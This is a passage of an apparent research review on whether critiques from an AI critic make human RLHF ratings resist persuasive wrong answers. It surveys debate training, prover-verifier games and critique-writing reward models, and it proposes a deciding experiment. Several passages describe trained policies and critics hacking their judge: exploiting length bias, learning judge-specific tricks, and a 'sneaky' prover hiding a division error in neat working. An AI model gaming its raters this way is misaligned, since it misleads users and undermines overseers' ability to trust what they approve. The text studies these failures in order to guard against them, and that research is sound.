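The critic exposes plain errors more reliably than persuasive ones, so the persuasion advantage grows from 18 to 28 points. The last two rows show the effect on questions the policy cannot solve, where persuasion is the only way to gain reward. Both are calculated with Shapira and colleagues' formula, using the approval rate as the reward and an optimisation strength β of 10.

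After training, raters with critiques would approve 28% of the wrong answers from the policy trained with critiques, while raters without critiques would approve 37% of those from the policy trained without them, so assistance would look better in the developer's own figures. But most users have no critic, and if they judge as unaided raters do, they would approve 42% of the wrong answers from the first policy and 37% from the second.

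Other numbers give the opposite result. A critic especially good at exposing invented quotations might cut approval of persuasive wrong answers to 15%, leaving an advantage of only five points. On questions the policy can solve, critiques that lower approval of wrong answers also strengthen its incentive to answer correctly, so it may make fewer errors overall. Only training a policy on assisted ratings can show which effect is larger.

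### The missing comparison

In their paper on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues described the experiment that would settle this question. It would compare the final policies that RLHF produces with and without critique assistance for the contractors. They did not run it because of the cost.

Nobody appears to have since published this comparison with human raters. Some researchers have trained a policy against a judge that reads critiques, but the judge was a language model. Others have tested trained policies on people, but no critic helped with the training ratings.

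### Training with an opponent

In the closest test so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one policy with an opposing critic and another without, as reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater. Both policies were Gemini 2.5 Flash-class models, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems were like those in a mathematics competition for strong school students. The researchers knew the answers but did not use them to train either policy.

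Without a critic, the judge read only the policy's solution. In the debate version, a critic first wrote an objection to it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so a solution with six votes gave the policy 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model played both roles, so the critic could improve along with the policy.

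The policy trained without a critic soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With the critic, this correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher (74.7% versus 72.6%). A policy rewarded by an answer checker reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the checker.

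The two versions differed in more than the critic. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower learning could have delayed exploitation of the judge, but it does not obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic could also exploit the judge's bias towards longer text. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless researchers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this exploit but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

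They report that a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues had a less encouraging result: the policy became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Both studies show that a critic can learn to persuade its judge when it is rewarded for winning. An obvious remedy is to reward the critic for moving the judge towards the known right answer. Kenton and colleagues found that this was possible but slow, perhaps because the judge was noisy and hard to sway.

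### What an opponent changes

In an earlier study at New York University, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether models trained to win debates make their judge more accurate. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, the reading test used in Wen and colleagues' study. Two copies of a Llama-3-8B model debated each question, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates. It could see only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote.

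The researchers also trained a "consultant", a model that argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. They call this a worst-case version of RLHF.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Consultancy training made the consultant more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before this training and 50% afterwards. If the judge's accuracy stayed at the overall average of 68%, its false approval rate must have risen from about 18% to about 32%. This calculation is not in the paper. It shows that accuracy can stay the same while false approval rises sharply, because approval of right answers rises too.

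The two kinds of training also changed how the models argued. By the end of training, debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as at the start. Consultants appeared to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked mainly on their own judge.

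It is less clear that rebutting an argument helped, which matters because a critique is a rebuttal. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the arguments to the judge, averaging the results over several stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Consultants for both answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Consultants for both answers, read together | 75% |
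| A debate, in which each side could reply | 77% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the case for both answers. Debates with only one turn, in which nobody could reply, produced verdicts as accurate as those from longer debates. A list of flaws may help less than a debate because it attacks one answer without making the case for another. But the debaters were small models and may have been poor at rebuttal.

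### Solutions that people can check

Neither debate study asked people to judge the trained models. OpenAI did this in a related experiment, although its training ratings did not come from people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model (the prover) to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a weaker model (the verifier) could check. The verifier predicted whether each solution was correct.

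The prompt told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover earned it for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so it learned from errors that had fooled the previous verifier. They then retrained the prover from its starting point.

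In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions without an assistant, with 45 seconds for each. The researchers excluded four contractors whose results were no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. They balanced correct and incorrect solutions so that a prover's solutions could not look easier to judge merely because more of them were correct.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on. By the end, it solved many more problems than the starting model, and people judged its solutions about as well. A prover trained only to reach correct answers solved the most problems, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. It began solving each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible.

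The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One of its later solutions works out what two people would each pay for paint to cover 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400. It sets out each step neatly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore has them buying four gallons and paying $100 each, when they need three gallons and owe $75 each.

In a pilot study, ten contractors found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds. They had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

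The pilot also tested a setup closer to ordinary RLHF that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. Retraining the verifier generally made it harder to exploit, but people became no better at judging the prover's solutions. The pilot's flaws make this weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that protecting an automatic judge also protects people.

Training a prover to write checkable solutions reduced its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put Kirchner and colleagues' figures at about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee leave the solver unchanged and train a second model, a translator, to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions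 and 22.3% for a single prover trained in a similar way to Kirchner's.

The translator keeps the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it was on 43% of these problems. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the translator then plays the same role as the sneaky one, trying to trick the verifier. They did not test the translations on people, so it is unknown whether readers would catch those errors.

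In both versions of the game, the verifier learned from problems with known answers. RLHF matters most where developers lack such answers. The human results show that training against a verifier can make solutions easier for people to judge. They do not show that raters with critiques would provide as good a training signal as the verifier did.

### Feedback that the policy cannot influence

Liang and colleagues' test of hindsight simulation in a simulated shop arguably comes closer to the missing comparison. It compared two chatbots, only one of which had a judge that had seen the outcome. People later did better with that chatbot, though its judge was a language model.

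The chatbot can influence what a customer expects, but a simulator that does not read the conversation determines what the customer gets. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot cannot gain by influencing those mistakes.

A critic cannot be independent in this way, because it has to read the answer it criticises. The policy can therefore change what the critic writes, for instance by describing a faulty step in terms the critic usually accepts. A critic that runs a program or looks up a quotation is closer to the simulator, because the policy cannot change the result just by rewording its answer.

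Hindsight also affected behaviour outside the shop. After training only on shop conversations, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse than the starting model on tests of truthfulness, invented facts and other problems. The chatbot trained with hindsight did better on these tests than the one trained on immediate feedback. A test of assisted ratings should therefore include some tasks not used in training.

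### Reward models that write critiques

Another approach puts the critique inside the reward model. Generative reward models compare two answers in writing before they choose one. Developers usually reward them for choosing the answer people preferred, but with only two options, a model can choose correctly for bad reasons.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to correct this with human critiques. Their training set had 60,000 pairs of answers, and 12,000 of these came with a person's written critique. From these critiques, a helper model learned to list the points that a good comparison should cover. It marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique, and scored the critique as

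2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With three matched points, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6/9, or about 0.67. The reward model received this bonus only if it had also chosen the preferred answer.

With a version of Qwen3 as the reward model, training with the bonus gave an average score of 69.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9 for training on preferences alone. In a larger model, GPT-5.5 judged the critiques unreliable for 17% of correct choices with the bonus and 26% without it.

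Li and colleagues then trained policies with several reward models, which few studies of critiques do. The policy trained with EnGRICH scored 87.1 on an instruction-following test, up from 84.8 before training, while the one whose reward model learned from preferences alone scored 83.7. The EnGRICH policy also scored highest on two tests of general answer quality.

None of these tests measures whether the policy misleads people. The seven benchmarks measure agreement with preference labels, which can contain raters' mistakes, and automatic evaluators scored the policies. Human critiques can also reflect raters' mistakes, since a person who has missed an error will not mention it. The rival methods that Li and colleagues tested also learn from critiques or preferences, and the tests do not measure how persuasive their policies are either.

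### More honesty, or errors that nobody catches

The argument for assisted ratings is that an error earns reward only if both the rater and the critic miss it. If unaided raters miss 40% of a policy's wrong answers and a critic independently misses 30%, both miss only 12%. For example, a critic that has the source text may catch an invented quotation that a hurried rater would miss. Once such tricks stop working, answering correctly may be the easier way for the policy to earn reward.

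Rarer errors also take longer to spread. Under Shapira and colleagues' p(1 − p) rule, errors that make up 12% of the policy's wrong answers would initially spread less than half as fast as errors that make up 40%, for the same difference in reward. This would give developers more time to notice a problem.

However, training rewards the 12% of errors that escape both the critic and the rater. A critic's test results describe the errors the policy made before training, and as training continues, more of the remaining errors are ones that both miss. The critic and the rater are also unlikely to be independent, since the critic may share the policy's misunderstandings and the rater may trust the critic.

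*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives a small example of raters adopting an AI assistant's mistake. On a yes-or-no question about a trade, three unaided raters correctly answered no. Three others, who saw a suggested reason for each answer, all said yes. The AI had favoured yes, although the raters could not see its confidence. The researchers chose this question because every assisted rater got it wrong, so it does not show how common the problem is.

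The natural answer is a better critic. Saunders and colleagues hoped that a critic as capable as the policy would notice flaws that people miss, and Shah and colleagues suggest using more AI assistance to critique the critique. Developers could also retrain the critic on errors it missed, much as Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier, but someone must first find those errors.

Kenton and colleagues' results support part of each argument. An improving critic protected the judge for many training steps, but only after the researchers had stopped the critic from exploiting the judge. Mathematics also suits critiques, because a critic can often point to a single false step. Uncaught errors seem a more serious risk on tasks where the critic can't do this, or when the critic stays the same while the policy learns.

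### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would train policies from the same starting model on two sets of ratings, one from unassisted raters and one from similar raters who see a critic's comments. A third set of policies, rewarded for actual correctness instead of ratings, would show how much accuracy the starting model could gain.

The tasks should be ones that raters often get wrong but whose answers experts or hidden tests can establish, such as long reading questions and hard programming problems. The policy and the reward model must both receive the full text, because the shortened stories in Wen and colleagues' study left little to reward except persuasion. The reward model should not see the critic's comments in either arm, so that they affect training only through the ratings, as in the original proposal.

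Both arms should have the same labelling budget in money, including the cost of running the critic. If reading critiques takes longer, the assisted arm would collect fewer ratings, as it would in practice. The researchers should train several policies in each arm, because one run might do well by luck, and compare them after similar amounts of optimisation. They should test each policy at several points during training, since Kenton and colleagues found that exploitation grew over time.

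New judges, who had not supplied training ratings, would then assess answers without knowing which policy wrote them. One group would work alone, like most users. Another would use the critic from training, and a third would use a different critic. The main measurements, taken before and after training, would be:

- the share of questions each policy answers correctly
- the false approval rate on questions that the starting policy and the policies from both arms all get wrong
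- the approval rate for correct answers
- the share of all answers that are wrong and approved

The second measurement separates persuasion from accuracy, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study. The last measurement shows how often people would be misled overall. That rate can fall even if the remaining errors become more convincing.

The test on people does not need to be large. Each arm would need about 380 judgements of wrong answers to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in false approval from 48% to 38%, and more if the same people judge many of them. Ratings for training would cost more. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 human judgements for their task-specific reward model, and collecting that many in each arm, at ten minutes each, would take about 2,800 hours. That is expensive for a university group but not for a company that already pays for ratings on a large scale.

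Assistance works if unaided judges approve fewer wrong answers from the model trained with it, provided that the model is correct as often and judges approve its correct answers as often. If only judges with the training critic approve fewer wrong answers, the critiques help raters without making the model less misleading to users. If judges with a different critic catch many errors that judges with the training critic approve, the model has probably learned to make errors that the training critic misses.
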